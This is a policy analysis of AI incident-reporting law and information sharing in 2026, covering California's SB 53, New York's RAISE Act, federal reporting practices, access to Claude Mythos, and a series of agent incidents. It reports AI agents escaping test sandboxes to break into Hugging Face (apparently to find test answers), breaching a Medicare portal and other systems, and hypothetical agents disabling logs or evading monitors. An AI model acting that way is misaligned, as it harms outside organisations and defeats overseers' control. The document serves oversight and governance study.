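California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect in January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed its final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
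| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations |
| Annual revenue that makes a developer "large" | Over $500 million | Over $500 million |
| Deadline for a report | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Who receives it | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
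| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for later violations |

In California, smaller developers of such models must also report incidents, but only large ones can be fined. The 24-hour warning goes to the appropriate authority, such as the police.

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to Fischer and Presta's *AI Goes Off Script* (2026), it sets a 72-hour reporting deadline and, like New York's law, uses essentially California's definition of an incident. Fischer and Presta found that no AI breakout so far had clearly met that definition.

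California's law requires a report of a "critical safety incident", which means one of four things:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- developers lose control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke this

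A catastrophic risk is one that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Most near misses and many successful break-ins fall outside this definition. For example, California officials said that the OpenAI agents' breach of Hugging Face did not have to be reported, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

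New York requires developers to report earlier and on less certain evidence. They must report whenever they "reasonably believe" that an incident has occurred, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*. This is sensible for a warning system because investigations take weeks, but it will also produce some false alarms.

California's reports are exempt from its Public Records Act, so journalists and competitors cannot demand them. The exemption covers the whole report, whether or not it contains a trade secret. In New York and Illinois, general freedom of information laws let officials withhold at least trade secrets and commercial information whose release would cause competitive harm. That protection is narrower than California's, because an embarrassing account of an accident may not help a competitor.

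SB 53, in the text that CounselStack reproduces, also lets the Attorney General or the Office of Emergency Services send incident reports and certain reports from developers' employees to "the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government, or appropriate state agencies". They must first "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. The clause doesn't require the developer's consent or limit what the recipient may do with the reports.

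The clause also weakens any later claim under *Monsanto*. A developer that reports to California knows from the statute that the state may pass its report to the federal government, so it can hardly argue that the state promised otherwise. But the clause uses the word "may", and nothing obliges California to send a report to anyone.

The New York State Senate's announcement says that the RAISE Act "expands access to critical safety incident reports", so the state's legislators evidently thought California's law restricted access to them too much. New York's new office may also consider additional reporting or publication requirements, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

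Another provision could leave New York with fewer reports. According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, the state's office can issue a regulation that accepts compliance with certain other rules instead of its own, even if those rules don't require any report to New York. Developers would then avoid filing twice, but New York would depend on whichever authority received the only copy. California's law contains a similar option for federal rules and guidance.

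### The federal channels of autumn 2026

In early October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted visa applications to a live government website. In response, the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It warned that a "failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), but a task force cannot create a legal duty by announcing one.

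At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the task force asked Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of technology, to design a process for reporting breaches, hacks and other incidents, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). A month later, Michael described progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents and sharing cybersecurity information. On 3 December the task force and company leaders set deadlines for four goals of their nonbinding accord, including hiring external safety auditors by the end of the month, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

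The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had already issued more concrete guidance in October, with ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test advanced agents. The ninth practice is to notify the government.

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a control incident as an event in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed, and those actions compromise the policies, controls or security measures that the operator set to limit the agent's task or keep it under human oversight. An event can qualify even if it affects nobody outside the company. A control near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent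 risk of one.

Suppose an agent switches off its own activity log during a routine coding task, and an engineer notices within a minute. The federal agencies would probably call this a control incident. California would require a report only if the agent had deceived its developer and shown a materially greater risk of catastrophe. If the engineer had blocked the command before it took effect, the federal agencies would call it a near miss, and California probably wouldn't count it as an incident.

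The federal definition also leaves out cases where an agent follows a malicious instruction hidden in a document. Because the agent acted on instructions, the agencies do not treat its actions as the primary cause, so the case is not a control incident. If the British bank's agent sent the forty unauthorised payments by itself, that was a control incident, since the agencies list unauthorised financial transactions as an example. But the same payments would count as an ordinary cyberattack if a thief had hidden an instruction in an invoice, even though the FCA and the model's developer would want to know about them just as much.

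According to Hoefer, the practices create channels for reporting incidents and near misses to all three agencies. It is less clear what the agencies may then tell others. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still listed sharing incident information as future work.

### What protects a voluntary report

A candid report may state what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Hoefer points out that these details are as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next accident. Exemption 4 and the Trade Secrets Act can keep the report from the public, but neither stops the agency that receives it from investigating the company, or a court from ordering the company to hand over its own copy.

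The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 offers more protection, for a narrower kind of information. It covers cyber threat indicators, such as the method an attacker used to get past a security control, and measures for defending against them. A company that shares these with the government under the Act gets several benefits:

- the information is exempt from freedom of information requests
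- nobody can sue the company for sharing it, provided the company used an approved route, usually through CISA
- sharing does not waive trade secret protection or legal privilege
- agencies generally may not use it to regulate the company's lawful activities

The Act also allows federal agencies to pass such information to each other for cybersecurity purposes. If an AI agent broke into another company's servers, a description of the weakness it exploited would probably qualify, but a description of a chatbot's dangerous medical advice would not. The protection covers only the act of sharing, so the victim of a break-in could still sue the developer for the damage.

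Congress has let CISA 2015 lapse twice. The law expired on 30 September 2025, came back on 12 November and lapsed again at the end of January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026). A funding bill revived it on 3 February. A further extension, approved in September, keeps it in force until 11 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). Banks, utilities and other industries had asked Congress to extend it to 2035, according to DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026).

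Information that companies share before the expiry date stays protected afterwards. The uncertainty is still harmful, because a company's lawyers must check the current law before every report, and incidents often occur before Congress has acted.

The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002, an older law with no expiry date, lets companies give what is now CISA information about vital systems and mark it as voluntarily submitted. Authorities and private plaintiffs generally cannot use that submission directly in a civil lawsuit without the company's written consent, though they can use the same facts if they obtain them elsewhere. The law could help a power company that reports an attack by an AI agent, but a developer reporting what happened inside its own test environment would have more trouble showing that critical infrastructure was involved.

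The task force has looked for broader legal protection. On 12 November it discussed how infrastructure operators could report attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*. The software company Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* reports that the task force urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for AI companies that report incidents. EconoTimes reported a discussion but no new legal protection. Even if Emergent is right, advice to federal agencies would not bind state attorneys general, private plaintiffs or the courts.

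### Where a Californian report may go

Suppose a developer in San Francisco gives an agent a routine software task in March 2027. The agent instead breaks into a hospital's network and changes the settings on several infusion pumps, injuring two patients. This is a loss of control that causes injury, so the developer must report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. The report names the hospital and the pumps and describes the secret monitoring system that the agent evaded.

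| Recipient | May California send it the report? |
|---|---|
| New York's AI office | Doubtful |
| NIST's testing centre | Yes |
| FDA | Yes |
| British AI Security Institute | Doubtful, unless the developer consents |

SB 53 may not let California officials share reports with New York, because "appropriate state agencies" most naturally means California agencies. The drafters named the federal government separately and could have named other states. But unlike Britain's section 348, SB 53 does not expressly forbid other disclosures or punish officials who make them. California's public records law also contemplates that agencies will share exempt records with other government bodies that agree to keep them confidential. An official could rely on that, but would probably ask the developer first.

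New York may not need California's copy of an incident report, because from January 2027 the developer must report to New York directly, and sooner than it must report to California. New York would need California's help mainly with information that only California received, such as a warning from a member of the public or one of the developer's employees.

The federal testing centre is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, part of NIST. SB 53 allows disclosure to "the federal government" without limiting the agency or purpose, so California may send the centre the full report. California would still have to consider whether the description of the monitoring system could help an attacker or a competitor. It could remove that description from most copies and let the testers read it under tighter security.

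Once NIST has the report, California's exemption from public records requests doesn't cover NIST's copy, so NIST would have to rely on Exemption 4 to withhold it. The developer received its assurance of privacy from California, and the Supreme Court left open in *Argus Leader* whether Exemption 4 requires such an assurance. California should therefore get an assurance from NIST before sending the report.

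The FDA regulates infusion pumps and might already know that some malfunctioned, because hospitals and manufacturers must report serious injuries involving medical devices. But those reports might not mention an AI agent, since the hospital may not know one was responsible. California can tell the FDA about the agent directly, under the same gateway it uses for NIST.

The FDA would find it harder to get the report from NIST. Under the Trade Secrets Act, NIST's staff would need either a law that authorises the disclosure or the developer's consent. If the 2015 law is still in force, and the developer also shared the details of the break-in under it, NIST's staff could pass those details on for cybersecurity purposes. They could also tell the FDA which pumps had accepted unauthorised commands and leave out everything about the developer's own operations. California can avoid this difficulty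 by sending the report to both NIST and the FDA, if its officials think to include the FDA.

The British institute is not among the recipients listed in SB 53, and sending the report through a federal agency would not help much. NIST's staff would again need legal authority to share it, and the Trade Secrets Act makes no exception for allied governments. The FDA's special power to share trade secrets abroad covers drug inspections, not reports about AI agents. As in the Ghent case, the easiest option is for California to ask the developer to inform the institute directly. California could also publish a general warning about the pumps.

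## Claude Mythos: which authorities learned what the model could do

In April 2026 the American developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, an AI model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software. Bank supervisors in many countries wanted to know how much danger their banks faced, but few could test the model. What they learned depended mainly on decisions by Anthropic and the White House.

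### Why Mythos worried bank supervisors

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. The company said the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. In Anthropic's tests, the model's first attempt at writing code to exploit a flaw worked in more than 83 per cent of cases, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is briefing the Financial Stability Board*.

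Many banks run old software that is hard to replace, and they often depend on the same suppliers. Pérez-Cruz argued in *A Mythos moment?*, a Bank for International Settlements bulletin, that models like Claude Mythos help both attackers and defenders, but that the costs may favour attackers. The risk to the financial system would depend partly on who had the best tools.

If a bank in New York uses Mythos to find a flaw in a database program that a bank in Frankfurt also runs, it can tell the program's maker, whose repair will protect both banks. But nobody in New York will find a flaw in a payments program that the Frankfurt bank wrote for itself. The Frankfurt bank has to run Mythos on that code, because a briefing about the model won't reveal the flaw.

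### Who had the model in spring 2026

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to about 40 companies, including Amazon, Apple and JPMorgan Chase, so they could fix their systems before attackers had similar tools. Some American authorities probably had access too, according to The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn*. In the week of the announcement, the US Treasury Secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called in the heads of the largest American banks to warn them. A week later, several of those banks confirmed they were testing the model.

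Britain also had technical knowledge early. By 15 April the AI Security Institute had tested Mythos Preview. Two ministers told businesses in an open letter that the model was "substantially more capable at cyber offense" than any the institute had tested before, according to Insurance Journal's *ECB to Quiz Bankers About Risks of Anthropic’s New AI Model* (2026). On 15 April Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, said in New York that Anthropic might have found a way to "crack the whole cyber risk world open". He said he had woken up to the news the previous Friday, three days after the public announcement, so the Bank may have had no earlier warning. British banks received a briefing within days of his speech.

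Supervisors in the euro area had much less information about the model. ECB staff were still gathering it so they could ask banks how prepared they were. The new head of the EBA described his agency's response as "a process that is starting". Michael Theurer, the chief supervisor at the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, said the banks he had met understood the threat but could not "test which vulnerabilities it is capable of identifying". StratNews Global's *EU Should Seek Access To Anthropic's Mythos* reports that he urged the European Commission and European governments to officially request the technology.

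Many finance officials were in Washington that week for the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. Several Europeans pressed their American colleagues to share what they knew, according to PYMNTS's *Global Finance Chiefs Call for Mythos Information Sharing*. Canada's finance minister wanted to raise the matter with other ministers. G7 finance chiefs discussed whether AI needed an international framework but did not agree on what to do next.

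The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together financial authorities from the G20 countries, also discussed Mythos on 15 April. Tiff Macklem, the Bank of Canada governor who led the FSB's work on monitoring risks, said it would share what it had "so that everybody is working with the right information", according to Claims Journal's *Global Financial Watchdog to Share Insights on Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026). But the FSB has no power to demand information from a company, so it could share only what its members knew, and most of them had never used the model.

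KSL's *Anthropic to brief global watchdog on cyber flaws exposed by Mythos* reports that in May Anthropic was preparing to brief members of the Financial Stability Board (FSB) at the request of its chair, Bailey. Nobody seems to have published the date of the briefing or what Anthropic said, so it is hard to judge how much the members learned. At the end of August, Bailey wrote to G20 finance ministers that frontier AI might change the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk, according to the FSB's *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (2026). He also told them to expect more vulnerabilities and faster repairs, as Wealth Professional's *Frontier AI is outpacing finance's defences, Watchdog chair warns G20* reports. The advice was useful and revealed nothing confidential, but it came almost five months after the announcement.

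### Export controls and the slow return

By May the White House had asked that distribution stay restricted, according to *Anthropic to brief leading finance ministries, central banks on Claude Mythos*. Anthropic nevertheless expanded Project Glasswing in early June to roughly 200 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners*.

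On 9 June Anthropic released two new models. Fable 5 was for the public and had safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The UK institute helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch.

Three days later the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. An official told Axios that the department acted after another company claimed to have bypassed the safeguards on Mythos. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (Kim, 2026) reports that the Commerce Secretary's letter imposing the controls warned that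 military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models. The two explanations are compatible, since spies could use a method of bypassing safeguards too.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no details of the concern. Officials had described the suspected weakness only orally, and the company had to work out which report they had relied on. So the government was slow to share safety information even with the developer, which was in the best position to fix the problem.

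MeriTalk reported that the department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to strengthen its safeguards and cooperate more closely with the government. About 100 American organisations had regained access to Mythos 5 a few days earlier, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026).

Foreign organisations waited longer for access to Mythos. In mid-July very few banks in Britain had it, and most of those were the British operations of American banks, according to Seers in *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call*. Bailey again asked the United States to cooperate, arguing that "no country can seal itself off" from systems that cross borders.

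The UK institute was testing Mythos 5 by July. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing it by 10 September, according to *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (The New Indian Express, 2026). ENISA had already received OpenAI's latest models. European supervisors could learn from ENISA's tests how capable Mythos 5 was, but the tests would not reveal the flaws in the Frankfurt bank's payments program. ENISA does not seem to have announced what it is allowed to tell the ECB or the Bundesbank about its results.

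### What the UK institute may demand and disclose

The AI Security Institute, a directorate of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, cannot compel developers to hand over their models, so it relies on agreements with them. The British government signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025. The memoranda set out general aims and are not legally binding. The detailed terms for testing unreleased models do not seem to be public, so outsiders cannot be sure what the institute is allowed to tell the Bank of England, let alone the ECB.

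The institute's conduct gives some indication of what it can disclose. It told ministers what it had found about Mythos Preview, and they published the main conclusion within eight days of Anthropic's announcement. In October the institute published research on how Mythos 5 had attempted an attack on real people during one of its tests. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reported in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that the model often gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets were simulated. A developer would probably not want this publicised, so either the agreement lets the institute publish unwelcome conclusions or Anthropic consented. In either case, it is unclear whether the institute could give another authority unpublished details, such as a method of bypassing a safeguard.

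Section 348 of the Financial Services and Markets Act does not cover what Anthropic tells the institute directly, because that information does not come from a financial supervisor. The Official Secrets Act 1989 protects sensitive security information but allows civil servants to disclose it as part of their official duties. The institute could therefore probably brief the Bank of England about Mythos if its agreement with Anthropic allowed this.

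The Bank would find it harder to reply to the institute. If a British bank told it in confidence about a flaw that Mythos had found, section 348 would restrict what the Bank could pass on, just as the section would restrict the FCA after a report about a faulty payment agent.

### The American request to test first

In early September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to American organisations only. It was the first model the company had released without submitting it to the UK institute, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). Anthropic said it was working with the US government to widen access, but did not explain why it had left the institute out.

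Politico gave a fuller explanation on 24 September, reporting that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which handles cybersecurity policy for the White House, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that a British official confirmed this to Bloomberg. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the request covered three models the companies had launched two days earlier: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

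The White House's request better explains why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute than retaliation does, because the request also applied to OpenAI. The institute had recently caught Mythos 5 misbehaving, but IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) noted that Anthropic had not linked that finding to its decision.

A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted its own systems to be secure before developers shared the models with partners. This is reasonable for a model that finds vulnerabilities, but a few allied testers add little risk when the model is about to go on general release, and an early test can find faults while the developer still has time to correct them. The official's argument is stronger for Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic gave only to selected organisations.

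The official also said that "they're American companies" and that the policy applied to every new frontier model. But the institute had helped to test Fable 5 before its launch in June, and it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in the week of its release in September. American testers may have gone first both times. If they hadn't, the policy was newer or less consistent than the official suggested.

Britain's public response was mild. After the release of Mythos 5.1, the Cabinet Office said the institute "continues to collaborate closely" with companies, including Anthropic. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that it did not have the model. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported fears in Britain that only Washington would review the most advanced models. But no statute allowed ministers to demand a model, and a public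 quarrel might have further reduced the institute's access.

By 11 October the White House had dropped the request, and developers could again share models with the institute before release, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which cited the Telegraph. It is unclear whether Anthropic then gave the institute Mythos 5.1.

American policy was hard for outsiders to follow. In July, CNBC reported that the administration was deciding which organisations could use new models, while a White House official denied that it gave approvals. The government finalised a voluntary framework for testing models in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A British supervisor can check whether section 348 and its regulations allow a disclosure, but a foreign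 authority that wanted Mythos had no comparable published rules to consult.

### What the network of institutes shares

In November 2024, testing bodies from nine countries and the EU formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members included Britain, the United States, Canada, Japan and Kenya. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

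The network's members mostly share methods. In their first joint exercise, several members ran the same tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 and compared the results to find out why different laboratories got different scores. In the second, they tested Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 in ten languages. Researchers could already download all three models, so no member had to reveal a developer's secrets. This work makes test results easier to compare, but an official in Nairobi would not learn from it what an unreleased American model can do. The network also has no published rule requiring members to share their findings about such models.

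Some countries cooperate more closely in pairs. In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested new versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, with the developers' agreement. Britain's 2026 agreements with Australia and Canada presumably allowed it to tell them something about Mythos, but no public record seems to show whether it did. Such agreements also help only if Britain has something to share, and while the White House's request was in force, Britain's institute could not produce its own early results on the models the request covered.

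### Whether secrecy law was the obstacle

Four restrictions determined who could use or test the models:

| Date in 2026 | Restriction | Who imposed it | Did the law require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 7 April | Only Anthropic's chosen partners could use Mythos Preview | Anthropic | No |
| By May | Anthropic should keep distribution limited | White House | No |
| 12 to 30 June | No foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 | US Commerce Department | Yes |
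| September to early October | The UK institute should wait for American tests | White House | No |

The export controls were legally binding but lasted only 18 days. As Anthropic described them, they applied to use of the models, not to reports about them. Export law can restrict technical information, so a cautious lawyer might have advised against sending a detailed test report abroad. But the controls cannot explain why European supervisors knew so little in April.

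Anthropic limited access mainly for security. Attackers could use a model that finds software flaws, or a list of flaws that nobody has fixed. Researchers usually tell only the software's maker about a flaw until a fix is ready, which is a good reason not to send such a list to dozens of central banks. But that practice doesn't justify withholding a general account of what the model can do or how many fixes banks should expect.

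Non-disclosure agreements may have stopped some of Anthropic's partners from describing what they found, though the terms do not seem to be public. The agreements would have done little to keep information from bank supervisors, who can generally demand answers from a bank regardless of what it has promised a supplier. The ECB could have questioned any bank it supervised that had tested Mythos, but its difficulty in April was that most European banks had not been able to test it.

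Secrecy laws could have limited some exchanges. Under the Trade Secrets Act, American officials would have needed legal authority or Anthropic's consent to give European supervisors the company's confidential information. Anthropic was itself preparing to brief the FSB, so it would probably have consented to sharing at least a general account. American bank supervisors already had a legal way to share information about flaws that banks found in their own systems. Since 1991, federal law has let them give supervisory information to foreign counterparts that agree to keep it confidential. In Europe, Article 78 of the AI Act would have made it hard for the AI Office to send confidential findings to the UK institute, but there is no sign that the office tried.

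No official seems to have publicly cited a secrecy law as the reason for withholding information about Mythos. Some may have done so in private, but Anthropic's choice of partners and American policy are enough to explain most of the gaps. The ECB and the Bundesbank lacked the information mainly because they and most of their banks never had the model. The UK institute had test results in April that would have interested them. Its agreement with Anthropic might have prevented it from sharing the unpublished details, but nobody has reported that the ECB or the Bundesbank asked for them.

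## The AI agent incidents of 2026: which authorities were told

Bank supervisors at least knew that Claude Mythos existed. In the same year, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were training or testing repeatedly strayed into other organisations' computer systems, often for weeks or months before any authority knew. The agents broke into a technology company and an Australian government website, took over a dormant wiki, submitted visa applications and sent the police a false tip. The developers often noticed late, and OpenAI then sometimes waited weeks to tell anyone.

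### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The models left their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to look for the answers to the test. About 700 agents took part, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing who was responsible. According to IAPP's *Notes from the AI Governance Center*, it alerted the authorities. It made the breach public on 16 July. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) notes that OpenAI has said it became aware of the problem only after this disclosure. If Hugging Face had told only the police, OpenAI might have taken much longer to recognise that the agents were its own.

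OpenAI then informed the EU's AI Office. On 31 July a Commission official said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the Commission about incidents before they became public, according to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. In Anthropic's case, a model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had also been in touch with law enforcement and other government authorities. Nobody seems to have published a list of those authorities.

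The AI Office knew the outline of the breach in July but still lacked the information it needed in the autumn. OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily handed over documents, but the office judged these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as relayed by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said on 9 October that the first requests had gone to the providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. The Commission gained enforcement powers over these companies on 2 August and can now fine them for supplying incomplete information.

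A European data protection authority may have received a separate report. HSF Kramer points out that British and EU law require organisations to report breaches of personal data even when no human carried out the attack. Hugging Face, which held the data, would have had to report the breach if it put anyone's personal data at risk. One authority could therefore have known what the agents took while another knew how they behaved. It is unclear whether any authorities shared what they knew with each other.

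California received no compulsory report. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state's Office of Emergency Services, said that the breach "did not meet the threshold" in SB 53, the state's law on advanced AI. Nobody had died or been injured, and KQED reported that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. State officials could still read about the breach in the news, and the Attorney General announced an investigation. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by 24 August OpenAI, which had opposed the law, was asking the state to strengthen it.

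The most detailed outside account came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, working with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI let them investigate, but Mission Local reports that it limited them to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. METR and Redwood also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. Their report in late August could therefore establish much of what the agents did, but not whether OpenAI should have told someone in May.

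Authorities learned of the breach fairly quickly, but none seems to have received a report about the irregular activity in May. Such a report might have led someone to question OpenAI's testing before July. This was mainly a failure to inform authorities. Nothing published suggests that a secrecy law stopped one authority from warning another.

### Whether EU law required a report

Lawyers disagree about whether Article 55 of the AI Act required OpenAI to report the breach to the AI Office. OpenAI had this duty only if the Act covered the models involved and the breach counted as a serious incident.

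The Act exempts research, testing and development on models that are not yet on the market. Küsters's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* concludes that this exemption probably puts the breach outside the reporting rules. In support of this view, OpenAI said that the model mainly responsible was an internal research model that it never released. But GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved, and it was already available in Europe. European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* argues that OpenAI therefore had a duty to report serious incidents involving that model.

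The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions either. MLex (2026) reports uncertainty about how this applies when a model escapes from a test meant to be contained. The Act defines real-world testing as a trial outside a laboratory to gather data, and an accidental escape hardly fits that description. The argument that the exemption does not apply is stronger for the released model, because the exemption covers only testing before a model goes on the market.

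Whether the breach was serious enough to count under the Act is also disputed. Fischer and Presta note that it arguably caused none of the harms in the Act's definition. Under the Commission's non-binding guidance, cybersecurity breaches can count. OpenAI had, however, signed the code of practice, which sets a deadline for reporting such breaches.

Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this breach was reportable but that future ones may not be. That seems right. One of the models was on the market, and OpenAI had signed a code that treats such breaches as reportable. If a future breach involves only unreleased models, their developer will have a reasonable legal argument for not reporting it.

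### The Medicare statistics portal

In June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government agency that compiles health statistics. The agent then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, which runs the public health insurance scheme Medicare, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records or other personal information.

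The Australian government has since given parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach. They are the main source for the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which uses Australian dates.

| Period | Length | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 days | Apparently nobody |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 days | OpenAI |
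| 10 to 19 September | 9 days | OpenAI, then Services Australia and Australia's cyber intelligence agency |

OpenAI found the breach during a review of past training and testing that it began after the Hugging Face incident. Its security team had documented the breach by 12 August. On 10 September the company emailed an inbox where members of the public can report security flaws to Services Australia. Staff check that inbox once a day and did not see the message for almost 36 hours.

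Services Australia confirmed the flaw on 15 September and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the cyber intelligence agency, the same day. The Prime Minister's office, the national cybersecurity coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear about it until nine days after the email. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. It also reports that Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier that month, and that Marles said Altman did not mention the breach.

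Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken too long, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026). OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating to give a detailed account, but accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. A premature report can waste the recipient's time, but OpenAI knew for four weeks about a flaw in a government website that an attacker might also have found. It could have described the flaw in a few lines, as it eventually did, and sent the rest later.

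There is no public evidence that any other authority knew about the breach before 10 September and could have warned Australia. California's law did not require a report. METR's investigation covered a period that began a week after the breach. The health statistics institute might have noticed the agent's failed attempt and alerted other agencies, but nobody has reported that it did. The AI Office is the most likely to have known, because it was already in contact with OpenAI when the company found the breach in August, but nothing suggests that OpenAI told it.

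If the AI Office had known, the law might have made it difficult to give Services Australia a detailed warning. Services Australia runs benefits and health payments and does not regulate AI, so it would probably not have qualified to receive confidential information under Article 78. But the AI Office could still have urged OpenAI to contact Australia, or told the Australian government in general terms to check the portal.

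For most of the three months, Australia received no warning because no authority anywhere had the information. For the last nine days, Services Australia had the email, and its staff took several days to check it and pass the news up. Some checking was reasonable, since a public inbox attracts false alarms, but a message from a well-known AI company admitting to a breach deserved a faster response.

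### RubyGems and the German wiki

RubyGems is a public registry from which programmers download software. According to independent researchers, OpenAI agents targeted it in May and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said it could not confirm the claim, and that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information.

The researchers published their account on 11 September. A week later, a Commission spokesperson said the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not filed a formal report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Euractiv presents this as a failure to follow the EU's rules, but acknowledges that the law is unclear about how serious an incident must be before it has to be reported. There may have been nothing to report if OpenAI's account is accurate, while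 if the researchers are right, the attempt was at least a near miss, which the Act does not require companies to report.

A formal report would still have been useful, because it must explain what the company is doing about the problem. Without one, the AI Office depended on published information and whatever OpenAI chose to tell it. It is unclear when the office first heard about the incident. If it learned from the researchers' article, no authority had the information for about four months, and once the article was published, little information remained that secrecy law could keep confidential.

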